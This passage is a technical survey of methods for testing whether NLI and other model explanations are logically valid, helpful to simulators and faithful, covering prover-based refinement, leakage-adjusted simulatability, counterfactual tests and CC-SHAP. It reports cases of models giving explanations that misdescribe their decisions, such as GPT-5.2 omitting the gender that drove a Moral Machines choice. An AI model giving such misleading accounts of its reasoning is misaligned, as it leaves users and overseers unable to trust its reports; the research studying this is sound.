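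### Whether the hypothesis follows

A model can also be consistent and give reasons that don't support its labels. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined whether human explanations avoid this problem. They considered only entailment pairs, for which an explanation *E* is logically valid if the premise *p* and the explanation together entail the hypothesis *h*:

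p ∪ E ⊨ h

The symbol ⊨ means that *h* is true in every situation in which everything on the left is true.

Researchers translated e-SNLI pairs and their explanations into logic by hand and judged 62.74% of the explanations valid. Half of the valid ones were needed for the argument. For example, "A violin is an instrument" is needed to infer that a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. The other half were redundant, such as "People are bandaging an injured head wound" when the premise already says that four people are bandaging a head wound. Another 17.65% of the explanations lacked a plausible premise, 9.80% contained a logical error, and 9.80% contained no discernible argument. These percentages are all multiples of 1/51, so they probably come from 51 explanations, although the paper describes a sample of 100.

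The redundant cases expose a weakness in the definition. If the premise already entails the hypothesis, it still does after "Paris is in France" is added, so that sentence counts as a valid explanation. The sentence "If the premise is true, so is the hypothesis" is valid for every pair. A useful check must also exclude irrelevant and trivial explanations.

### Rewriting explanations until a prover accepts them

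Translating by hand is slow and requires experts. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated it with a system called Explanation-Refiner. A language model translates the pair and its explanation into logic, and Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, tests whether the hypothesis follows. For the violin pair, the main formulas are:

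- Explanation: ∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))
- Premise: Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)
- Hypothesis to prove: ∃x, y, e (Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y))

Here *e* is the event of playing, its agent is the player, and its patient is the thing played. The premise formula leaves out the smile and the turquoise background. Isabelle treats "Violin" and "Instrument" only as names, so the proof fails without the explanation.

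The language model first corrects any syntax errors that Isabelle reports, then proposes a proof. If a step fails, the system sends that step back to the language model, which rewrites the explanation. It also removes sentences that the proof doesn't use. This repeats for up to ten rounds.

In one pair, a woman is looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The explanation was "The lady is looking through a photo album which is a type of book." Most people would accept this, but the proof failed. The first rewrite stated separately that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book, but the proof failed again. It succeeded after the language model added that a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. The earlier versions had not connected perusing something to being "with" it. The added sentence also nearly restates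 the inference, and it makes the sentence about photo albums unnecessary.

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improved the method with a system called Faithful-Refiner. The system analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it into formulas, and checks whether words such as "all" and "some" are in the right places. It also tries to prove "False" from the formulas. If it succeeds, the formulas contradict each other, and a proof of the hypothesis would be worthless because anything follows from a contradiction. The table shows the percentage of 100 e-SNLI explanations that each system could prove valid, before and after rewriting.

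| Language model | Explanation-Refiner, before | After | Faithful-Refiner, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 84% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 71% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 30% | 32% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 51% | 36% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 69% | 41% | 95% |

The same method did less well on longer arguments. On WorldTree, a set of science questions whose explanations have up to 16 sentences, Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 went from 7% to 73%.

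The "before" columns are a poor measure of how many human explanations are valid. They range from 13% to 41%, although the original explanations came from the same annotators and only the language model and the procedure changed. In the 2024 experiments, Llama-2-70B successfully refined only 7% of the e-SNLI explanations, but 65% when GPT-4 did the translation into logic, so many of the failures must have come from the translation.

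Human reviewers found that none of the explanations GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refined for e-SNLI conflicted with common sense or merely repeated the premise and hypothesis. But the photo-album example shows that an explanation can pass this review while doing little more than asserting the inference it should explain.

### What the prover cannot check

A prover checks whether one formula follows from others, but not whether the formulas preserve the meaning of the original sentences. A translation that turns "some animals" into "all animals" can make a proof easier. When Quan and colleagues removed the check on "all" and "some" from the DeepSeek-V3 version, the share of explanations proved valid on e-SNLI rose by one percentage point to 96%, but a manual review of 100 formal theories found that errors in translating these words had become more common by six percentage points.

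Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, measured this problem directly, using several methods to translate arguments into logic. On e-SNLI, the prover accepted up to 99.7% of a method's outputs. When a language model also had to judge that the output kept the original meaning, the highest rate was 66.3%. The judge was the same model that wrote the translations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the second figure is only approximate. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt that "95% proved valid" means "95% are sound arguments in English".

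Xu and colleagues also explain how repeated revision can damage a correct translation. If a check wrongly rejects the translation, the system revises it and may change its meaning in a way that no other check catches. Their system also keeps any revision that brings the prover closer to acceptance, even if its judges have flagged a change of meaning.

Validity also depends on which logic the prover uses. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) give the example of inferring "you are permitted to submit the assignment" from "you are obliged to submit the assignment". Ordinary first-order logic needs an extra premise for this, but a logic designed for obligations has the rule built in, so the same explanation can be complete in one logic and incomplete in another. On 103 mostly ethical and logical problems, including some adapted from e-SNLI, the highest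 share of valid explanations was 77.67%, achieved by GPT-4o with a logic of obligation. First-order logic did better on the commonsense problems.

### Proofs in place of sentences

Abzianidze proposes using a proof as the explanation, which would avoid having to translate free-text explanations. The proof would come from LangPro, a program that decides NLI labels by searching for counterexamples. To test whether "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly", LangPro assumes that both are true. This leads to two cases, both impossible. Either something hovers without flying, or many and few of the same things do the same thing. No counterexample remains, so the sentences contradict each other.

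LangPro records the rule it applied at every step and the lines it applied the rule to, so a program can check each step. On SICK, an older NLI dataset, LangPro is 84% accurate, and 94% of the entailments and contradictions it predicts are correct.

For LangPro, such a proof is also faithful, because LangPro reaches the label by building the proof. If a neural network learned to write similar proofs from examples, its proofs would not necessarily be faithful, because it could choose the label from a cue word and write a correct proof afterwards. The proof would be easier to check than a sentence, but checking it would show only whether it supports the label, not how the network chose the label.

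### Valid but unfaithful, and faithful but invalid

An explanation can be valid but unfaithful, just as the explanation for the stick pair was plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a classifier labels the violin pair "entailment" only because "instrument" is a general word, and a second component generates the explanation "A violin is an instrument." The prover accepts this explanation, but it is unfaithful because the classifier did not use the premise.

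If a model predicts entailment because the hypothesis contains a general word, a faithful explanation would be "The hypothesis contains a general word, and such hypotheses are usually entailed." This explanation is still invalid, because facts about word frequencies don't help show that a woman playing a violin is playing an instrument.

An explanation can also be faithful but invalid when the model reasons badly about the scene. If a model treats anyone holding a violin as playing it, "She is holding a violin, so she is playing an instrument" may describe its decision exactly. A prover would reject this argument, but it would be more useful than a valid one to a person looking for the model's mistake.

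Refinement could therefore make explanations less faithful. Quan and colleagues applied it to sentences written by human annotators, where there was no model decision to misreport. If someone applied it to the classifier's accurate sentence about general words, the proof would fail, and the language model might replace the sentence with "A violin is an instrument." The new explanation would pass the check but would no longer show that the classifier had ignored the premise.

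## Testing whether explanations help predict the model's output

People who understand how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and colleagues used this idea to test explanations. A *simulator*, which can be a person or another model, sees an input and tries to predict the output of the model under study, once with the model's explanation and once without it. If the explanation improves the predictions, it carries some information about the model. Researchers call this property *simulatability*.

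The simulator has to predict the model's output even when that output is wrong. Suppose a model labels the violin pair "neutral" and explains that a violin may not be an instrument. The correct label is "entailment", because a woman playing a violin is playing an instrument. A human grader would reject the explanation, but a simulator that reads it will correctly predict "neutral". If the model had instead explained that a violin is an instrument, the grader would have approved, but the simulator would have predicted "entailment" and been wrong about the model's output.

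The simulator also has to differ from the model under study. Chan, Nie and colleagues (*FRAME*, 2022) point out that a model would predict its own outputs perfectly without any explanation, so an explanation could not improve its predictions. Researchers therefore use another model and assume that it reasons about the task similarly.

### When the explanation gives away the output

The obvious measure is the simulator's gain in accuracy,

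gain = Acc(ŷ | x, e) − Acc(ŷ | x),

where x is the sentence pair, e is the explanation and ŷ is the model's output.

In one e-SNLI premise, a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is neutral, and the human explanation is "You can not infer they are at church." Hase and colleagues' simulator predicted the label correctly with this explanation and incorrectly without it, so the explanation counts as helpful. But it only restates the label, and the word "neutral" would have worked as well. Chan and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that the predicted label is more consistent with the prediction than any other explanation could be, so a sound measure of consistency should score it highest.

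Hase and colleagues call an explanation *leaking* if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. They estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, and about 85% of those in CoS-E. They don't consider this a fault, since most explanations will leak. But a raw gain in the simulator's accuracy doesn't show whether the simulator used the reason in the explanation or only the output it leaked.

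### The leakage-adjusted score

Their solution is *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), which they compute in four steps:

1. Have the simulator predict each output from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, put the item in the leaking group. Otherwise, put it in the non-leaking group.
2. For each item, take the difference 1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x], where 1[…] is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the information after the bar and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 if the explanation corrected the simulator, −1 if it misled the simulator, and 0 if it made no difference.
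3. Average these differences within each group, which gives LAS₁ for the leaking items and LAS₀ for the others.
4. Average the two groups: LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

The last step weights both groups equally, however many items they contain. Without it, the leaking items would determine almost the whole score.

The simulator is a T5-Base model trained on the outputs of the model under study. Hase and colleagues hid the sentence pair in some training steps and the explanation in others, so that one network could predict from the sentence pair, the explanation, or both. When they trained the simulator without hiding either input, it relied too heavily on explanations and did badly without them, which would have inflated the measured gain from adding explanations.

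An invented test with 100 items shows how much the adjustment can matter:

| Group | Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 97 | 87 | 97 | 10/97 ≈ +0.103 |
| Non-leaking | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1/3 ≈ −0.333 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 98 | +0.09 |

The raw gain is 9 points, but the adjusted score is ½ (0.103 − 0.333) ≈ −0.115. A single item makes the score negative, because each non-leaking item here counts as much as 32 leaking ones. If the simulator had still been right about two of the three non-leaking items, the score would have been about +0.05.

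In the e-SNLI test set of 9,824 pairs, 3% is still about 295 items, so no single prediction matters this much for human explanations. But some models leak far more often, and Hase and colleagues note that the confidence interval widens when the non-leaking group is very small. For one of their designs, the interval reached ±8.59 points on the validation set.

The name "non-leaking" can also mislead, because the group contains explanations that suggest the wrong output as well as explanations that suggest none. For example, "A woman is a person" fits both an entailment and a contradiction, but a simulator given only this sentence might guess entailment. The explanation would then count as leaking if the model's output was entailment and as non-leaking if it was contradiction. With three labels, the simulator will also guess some outputs correctly by chance, and those items will count as leaking.

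### Scores for human and generated explanations

Hase and colleagues scored their four T5 designs and the human explanations on e-SNLI. For the human explanations, the simulator had to predict the human label. The generator receives a label to explain in the RA designs but not in the RE designs. The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the main run.

| Explanations | LAS, main run | LAS, two further runs | Simulator accuracy with explanation |
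|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 1.68, 5.34 | 98.36% |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 4.93, 5.14 | 99.84% |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 2.12, 2.21 | 99.97% |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 1.19, 1.35 | 93.87% |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −5.55, −4.66 | 93.72% |

The designs that explain a given label scored higher than their counterparts in every run, and on CoS-E as well. Hase and colleagues found different causes for the other two designs' low scores. MT-RE's non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator, while ST-RE's explanations tended to leak on pairs where the output was already easy to guess.

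The formula favours generators that receive the model's output. When an explanation alone reveals the output, a simulator that also has the sentence pair will nearly always predict it correctly, so the gain in the leaking group is roughly the share of items the simulator gets wrong without the explanation. To score well in this group, a generator has to reveal the output on difficult pairs. A generator that receives the output can do this reliably, whether or not its explanation describes how the model produced it.

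The claim that some models reach roughly human-level scores is less well supported than the ranking of the designs. The intervals for ST-RA and human explanations overlap. When RoBERTa-Large replaced T5 as both the classifier and the simulator, human explanations scored −1.09 ± 2.69 and ST-RA scored 4.74 ± 9.68, and neither result differs clearly from zero. Sorting the items into as many as 100 levels of leakage instead of two had less effect, usually changing the T5 scores by less than a point.

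### Comparison with human simulators

Three of the researchers simulated 600 items themselves to check whether T5 was a reasonable stand-in for a person. The items came from both datasets, with explanations from people and from ST-RA. For each item, one researcher saw only the input, another saw only the explanation, and the third saw both, giving 1,800 responses in total.

The researchers' judgments matched T5's fairly well on leakage (a rank correlation of 0.53) and less well on whether an individual explanation helped (0.29). The researchers could tell the output from the explanation in 87 of the 214 items that T5 classed as non-leaking. A human reader would class those 87 as leaking, and each item in the non-leaking group usually has more weight. Where an explanation had helped or misled T5, it had no effect on the researchers in about two-thirds of the cases, often because it hadn't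 confused them or because they could already guess the output.

People were also better at predicting human labels, while T5 was better at predicting model outputs. T5 had trained on the model's explanations and outputs, but the researchers had no training period. T5 could therefore have learned to associate certain phrases with certain outputs, which would help it predict the model without helping a human reader understand anything.

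Crowd workers rated explanations for another 200 items from each dataset on a five-point scale. Their ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked, even though the workers had been told to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer.

### Helpful but unfaithful

A post-hoc explanation can have a high leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a classifier predicts "contradiction" only because of the word "empty-handed", but the explanation given is that holding a stick implies using hands. A simulator that was unsure about the pair will now correctly predict "contradiction", so the explanation gets full credit although it omits "empty-handed".

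Hase and colleagues see helping others understand one's internal reasoning as a central purpose of explanation, and they treat successful prediction as the sign of that understanding. They say LAS is better than similarity to human text at identifying when explanations support a model's actual behaviour. They use "human-level" to mean only that the explanations affected the simulator's accuracy about as much as human ones did. This is a good case for preferring LAS to BLEU, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a simulator can predict the stick classifier's output while being wrong about the reason for it.

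Chan and colleagues describe consistency with the label as a prerequisite for faithfulness, but not a full measure of it. A low score is also hard to interpret, because even a perfectly faithful explanation can't raise the score on a premise-hypothesis pair if the simulator could already guess the model's output without it.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, demonstrated the problem by hiding information from an explanation generator. They used a version of e-SNLI in which a picture replaces the premise. A generator that receives only the label cannot describe anything about the pair, but its explanations had the highest LAS:

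| What the generator received | LAS | Sia and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, picture and label | 0.047 | 0.126 |
| Hypothesis only | −0.035 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | −0.055 |
| Label only | 0.068 | −0.245 |

The scores of 0.047 and 0.068 differ by about two points, less than the uncertainty in some of Hase and colleagues' scores, so the two may be equal. Even a tie would be a serious weakness, because an explanation written without any knowledge of the scene should not score as well as one written with it.

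### Rewriting the hypothesis

Sia and colleagues avoid leakage by never showing the explanation to a simulator. They use it to construct a new hypothesis and check whether the model under study gives the label that the explanation implies. For example, if the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation of an entailment is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl". A model that accepts its own explanation should label this entailment too. For a contradiction explained by "A is not B", the new hypothesis replaces A with B, and the expected label changes to entailment. The score is

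1 − d(p(ŷ′), p(y′)),

where p(ŷ′) holds the model's probabilities for the new hypothesis, p(y′) puts all the probability on the expected label, and d is a distance between them. In the version shown in the table, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the score can be negative.

The generator that received everything scored highest on this measure, and the one that received only the label scored lowest. However, the measure is valid only if the explanation covers everything relevant to the label, which e-SNLI did not require for contradictions. For the stick pair, replacing "empty-handed" gives "An adult is walking away, holding a stick." The expected label is entailment, but the premise doesn't mention walking, so an accurate model would predict "neutral" and its explanation would score lower.

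The substitution can also produce nonsense. If the hypothesis is "the boy is outside" and the explanation is that tire swings are usually outside, a naive replacement gives "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues used a language model for the rewriting to avoid such cases, but report that errors in this step still affected the scores.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

In *counterfactual simulatability*, a simulator uses the explanation of one answer to predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions. Leakage is much less of a problem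 here because stating the answer about eagles does not by itself reveal the answer about penguins.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks other than NLI. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and in Stanford Human Preference (SHP) the model chooses the better of two replies to a post. Language models wrote related questions for each explanation, ten for StrategyQA and six for SHP. The simulator then judged whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implied an answer to each new question. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't, so with the second explanation Chen and colleagues would leave out the question of whether pigs can use chopsticks.

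They call the remaining set of questions C\* and define two measures:

precision = the share of questions in C\* for which the model's answer matches the simulator's prediction

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in C\*

An explanation with high generality leads to predictions about many different questions. Precision, shown in the table, is the percentage of those predictions that are right. The simulators were people for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for SHP, where it agreed with human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

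| Model | Order | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Explanation first | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answer first | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | Explanation first | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | Answer first | 83.9 | 91.5 |

Chen and colleagues expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise, meaning a better guide to the model's other answers, but found no clear difference. Their table shows small average differences, which their text reports in the opposite direction.

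Sensible explanations weren't more precise either. GPT-4 wrote that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Across explanations for the same question, precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found them (0.012, compared with 0.388 between two people's plausibility ratings). Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

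This kind of test could expose the stick classifier. If researchers change the premise so that the adult holds nothing, a reader of the explanation will no longer expect the classifier to predict a contradiction, but it still will. If the adult holds an umbrella instead, the reader will correctly expect it to predict a contradiction, so the unfaithful explanation will appear precise. The result depends on which inputs the researchers alter, and how.

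Precision also has no baseline, even though random guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time and a simulator may predict the right answer without any explanation. When a simulator has to add knowledge of its own, the explanation may not be the cause of its mistakes. For example, one explanation in the study is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

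### Self-explanations from recent models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added a baseline and took their altered inputs from real data. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, none of which is an NLI dataset. Six consist of tables about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the model chooses which group of people or animals a self-driving car should spare.

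For the six ordinary tables, the two cases in a pair are real records that differ in one or two features. The model under study answers the question about one case and explains its answer, with the order of answer and explanation varied at random. Five smaller or cheaper models then each predict its answer for the other case. They always see the first case and the model's answer to it, and they make one prediction with the explanation and one without. The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*,

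NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve. For example, explanations from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model raised average accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%. That is 10.82 of a possible 29.63 points, or an NSG of 36.5%.

This was the highest score, and the lowest was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen 3 model. All 18 models had positive scores, with absolute gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. Scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but not consistently among the proprietary models. In the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more informative than the much longer reasoning traces, perhaps because the relevant parts of the traces were harder for the predictors to identify.

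Any reasonable explanation of an answer might help the predictors, so a positive gain doesn't show that a model's explanations contain special information about that model. Mayne and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to another family. The table covers the top three models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Reported difference in points |
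|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and each difference is statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But roughly nine-tenths of the 11.0–36.5% gain remained when the explanation came from a model without access to the original model's reasoning, so most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. Models that agree on an answer may often agree for the same reasons, in which case the other model's explanations would be partly accurate too. The small remaining difference is still the best evidence here for self-knowledge.

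Some of the gain also came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a model had given the same answer to both cases, the predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Their gain was about a quarter of the possible improvement, while the others gained about a third. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors are not state-of-the-art, and that a more capable one might improve more with explanations or need them less.

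NSG also varied widely between tasks, averaging 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had negative scores. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −30.4%, so predictors did considerably worse with its explanations than without them. In an experiment with one Qwen model on the other six datasets, NSG fell as the two cases became less alike. A similar test on SNLI could use the three hypotheses written for each caption, but these often have little in common, so an explanation of one may imply nothing about the others.

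Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. The definition includes cases where predictors were already wrong before reading the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors. The model under study may also have answered inconsistently in some cases. For two models, the researchers estimated that the highest possible NSG given such inconsistency was 77.8% and 91.0%, but both models achieved only about 35%.

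In one Moral Machines case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, so anyone relying on it would have predicted that the model would go straight on again.

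## Testing whether label and explanation depend on the same input

A simulator can predict a model's output correctly without identifying what produced it. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead examined how a model uses its input. If one model produces both a label and an explanation that describes how it chose that label, the two should depend on the same evidence.

They chose such models because they doubted that the explanation alone should determine the label, as it does in explain-then-predict models. On e-SNLI, where human explanations nearly always reveal the label, adding the premise and hypothesis to the explanation raised a classifier's accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%, so those explanations often left out something the classifier needed. A single model that produces both label and explanation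 avoids this problem, but it could still learn to label pairs and to imitate annotators' explanations as two separate skills.

Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base on e-SNLI and on both versions of CoS-E to write a label followed by an explanation. On e-SNLI, the model labelled 90.81% of pairs correctly, compared with 90.95% for a T5 model that gave only labels.

### Adding noise

T5 converts each input token into a vector before processing it. Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² to these vectors, without retraining the model. At each noise level, they counted how many labels had changed and scored the quality of the explanations. The score is like the simulatability gain, but the simulator, a separate T5 model, has to predict the correct label instead of the studied model's output. This is because that output turns into gibberish at high noise levels.

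One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

A model would fail the test if its labels changed at low noise levels while its explanations stayed good, or the other way round. Most label changes happened at noise variances between 15 and 30 on e-SNLI, and between 10 and 20 on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues judged that the explanations deteriorated over similar ranges on all three datasets, so T5 passed.

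### Removing important words

The second test checks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. It has three steps:

1. For each input token i, calculate how strongly the model's output scores respond to a small change in that token's vector: importance(i) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁. Here xᵢ is the token's vector, ℓₖ is the score of output token k, and ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute values. Summing over the label's tokens gives the importance for the label, and summing over the explanation's tokens gives the importance for the explanation.
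2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that matter most for one of the two outputs, in both the training and the test data, and retrain the model.
3. Measure how much the *other* output suffers, and compare this with masking the same number of random tokens.

Retraining adapts the model to gaps in its input, so a drop in performance more likely comes from the missing words than from the gaps themselves.

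On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking. Wiegreffe and colleagues would have accepted a notable difference in either comparison as a sign of agreement, so T5 passed this test too.

### Why a model can pass and still mislead

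Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as a necessary sanity check, not proof of faithfulness. An explanation cannot accurately describe the model's decision unless it is based on the same evidence as the label, but it can meet that condition and still misdescribe how the model used the evidence.

Suppose T5 predicted its label for the stick pair from "empty-handed" alone and then generated the explanation that holding a stick implies using hands. Noise affects every word, so it would disrupt both the label and the explanation. Masking "empty-handed" would also disrupt both, because the explanation depends on that word too. The model would probably pass both tests even though its explanation was unfaithful.

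Another weakness of the noise test is that the same decoder writes the label and the explanation in one string. At high noise levels, T5 often failed to write the marker that separates them, and Wiegreffe and colleagues then counted the label as wrong, so accuracy fell to zero instead of the one-third expected from guessing. Some of the joint decline therefore shows only that the decoder had stopped working.

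Random masking is also an easy baseline to beat, because it often removes words such as "a" and "the", whereas almost any sensible way of labelling or explaining a pair relies on its nouns and verbs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticise both tests for their loose thresholds and for design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues did not justify or vary.

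The second criticism is slightly unfair, because Wiegreffe and colleagues did compare several ways of calculating importance on CoS-E. But their comparison also showed that which words count as important depends heavily on the method. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input performed about equally well, yet they shared only 17% of the tokens in their top 10% and 31% in their top 30%.

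### Testing the quality score

The noise and masking tests both rely on the explanation-quality score, which gives odd results on e-SNLI. Human explanations scored 7.77 points, but T5's scored −0.86 even without noise, meaning that they made the correct label slightly harder to predict. When T5 predicts the wrong label, an explanation that supports that label makes the correct one harder to predict. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can result from wrong labels as well as poor explanations. If noise merely changed T5's labels, the score would fall even if every explanation still supported its new label well.

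In *FRAME*, Chan and colleagues tested this score and three others against three requirements:

- An "explanation" that simply states the model's output should get the highest score.
- The score should change when the explanation's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
- The score should not depend on how accurate the model under study is.

The table shows e-SNLI results in percentage points for three of the scores, using the model's output as the explanation. The last column gives the difference between the scores for correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs, which should be small.

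| Score | Value for stating the output | Change when the meaning changes | Difference between correct and incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Wiegreffe and colleagues | −1.70 ± 8.25 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| Similar to Hase and colleagues' | 9.10 ± 0.61 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
| Chan and colleagues' | 54.77 ± 4.27 | 40.83 | 1.85 |

The score used in the noise and masking tests did badly on the first requirement, as it was negative on average and varied by more than eight points between training runs. Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, which they say gives a predictor so much knowledge of language that the explanation's contribution is hard to isolate. They therefore trained their own predictors from scratch.

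This made the score much steadier, but the value of 54.77 is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation seems more useful when the predictor is inaccurate without it. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so their predictor must have been right on at most about 45% of pairs without the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues' pretrained predictor was right on 90.95%, so it could gain only about nine points.

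Chan and colleagues did not rerun the noise and masking tests, so their results cast doubt on how those tests measured explanations but not on the idea behind them.

### Comparing word contributions with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that needs neither retraining nor a separate predictor. It compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

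It uses *Shapley values*, which come from a method for dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together. Here the "payment" is the probability that the model gives to an output word, and the input words share it. To find the contribution of word j, take a selection S of the other words and compare the model's probability with and without j. Then average this difference over all possible selections:

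φⱼ = (1/N) · Σ_S [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

N is the number of input words, val(S) is the probability when the model receives only the words in S, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of selections of |S| words from the other N − 1. The published formula omits the factor 1/N, but this factor cancels in the next step. A word that makes the output less likely gets a negative value. The number of selections doubles with each additional word, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample. Even with sampling, one example takes about four minutes.

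The rest of the calculation has three steps:

1. For each output word t, divide the contributions by the sum of their absolute values: rⱼᵗ = φⱼᵗ / Σᵢ|φᵢᵗ|.
2. Average these ratios over all the words of the explanation. If the answer has more than one word, do the same for the answer.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of ratios. It is 1 if the words have the same relative contributions to both outputs, 0 if the lists are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

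An invented example illustrates this with three words from the stick pair and an explanation of two words, "using" and "hands".

| Output | "holds" | "stick" | "empty-handed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to "contradiction" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ratios for "contradiction" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Contributions to "using" | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ratios for "using" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Contributions to "hands" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
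| Ratios for "hands" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average for the explanation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The cosine similarity is

(0.1 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.2) / (√0.66 · √0.36) ≈ 0.49.

If the model had instead written that "empty-handed" usually goes with contradiction, the explanation's ratios might have been 0.1, 0 and 0.9, giving a score of about 0.99. CC-SHAP would then correctly give the faithful explanation the higher score.

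In the example, the input words contributed half as much in total to "hands" as to "using", but both count equally after the first step. This is a drawback because, in a full sentence, grammatical words such as "is" and "the" count as much as the words that give the reason. An accurate explanation could get a low score because of them.

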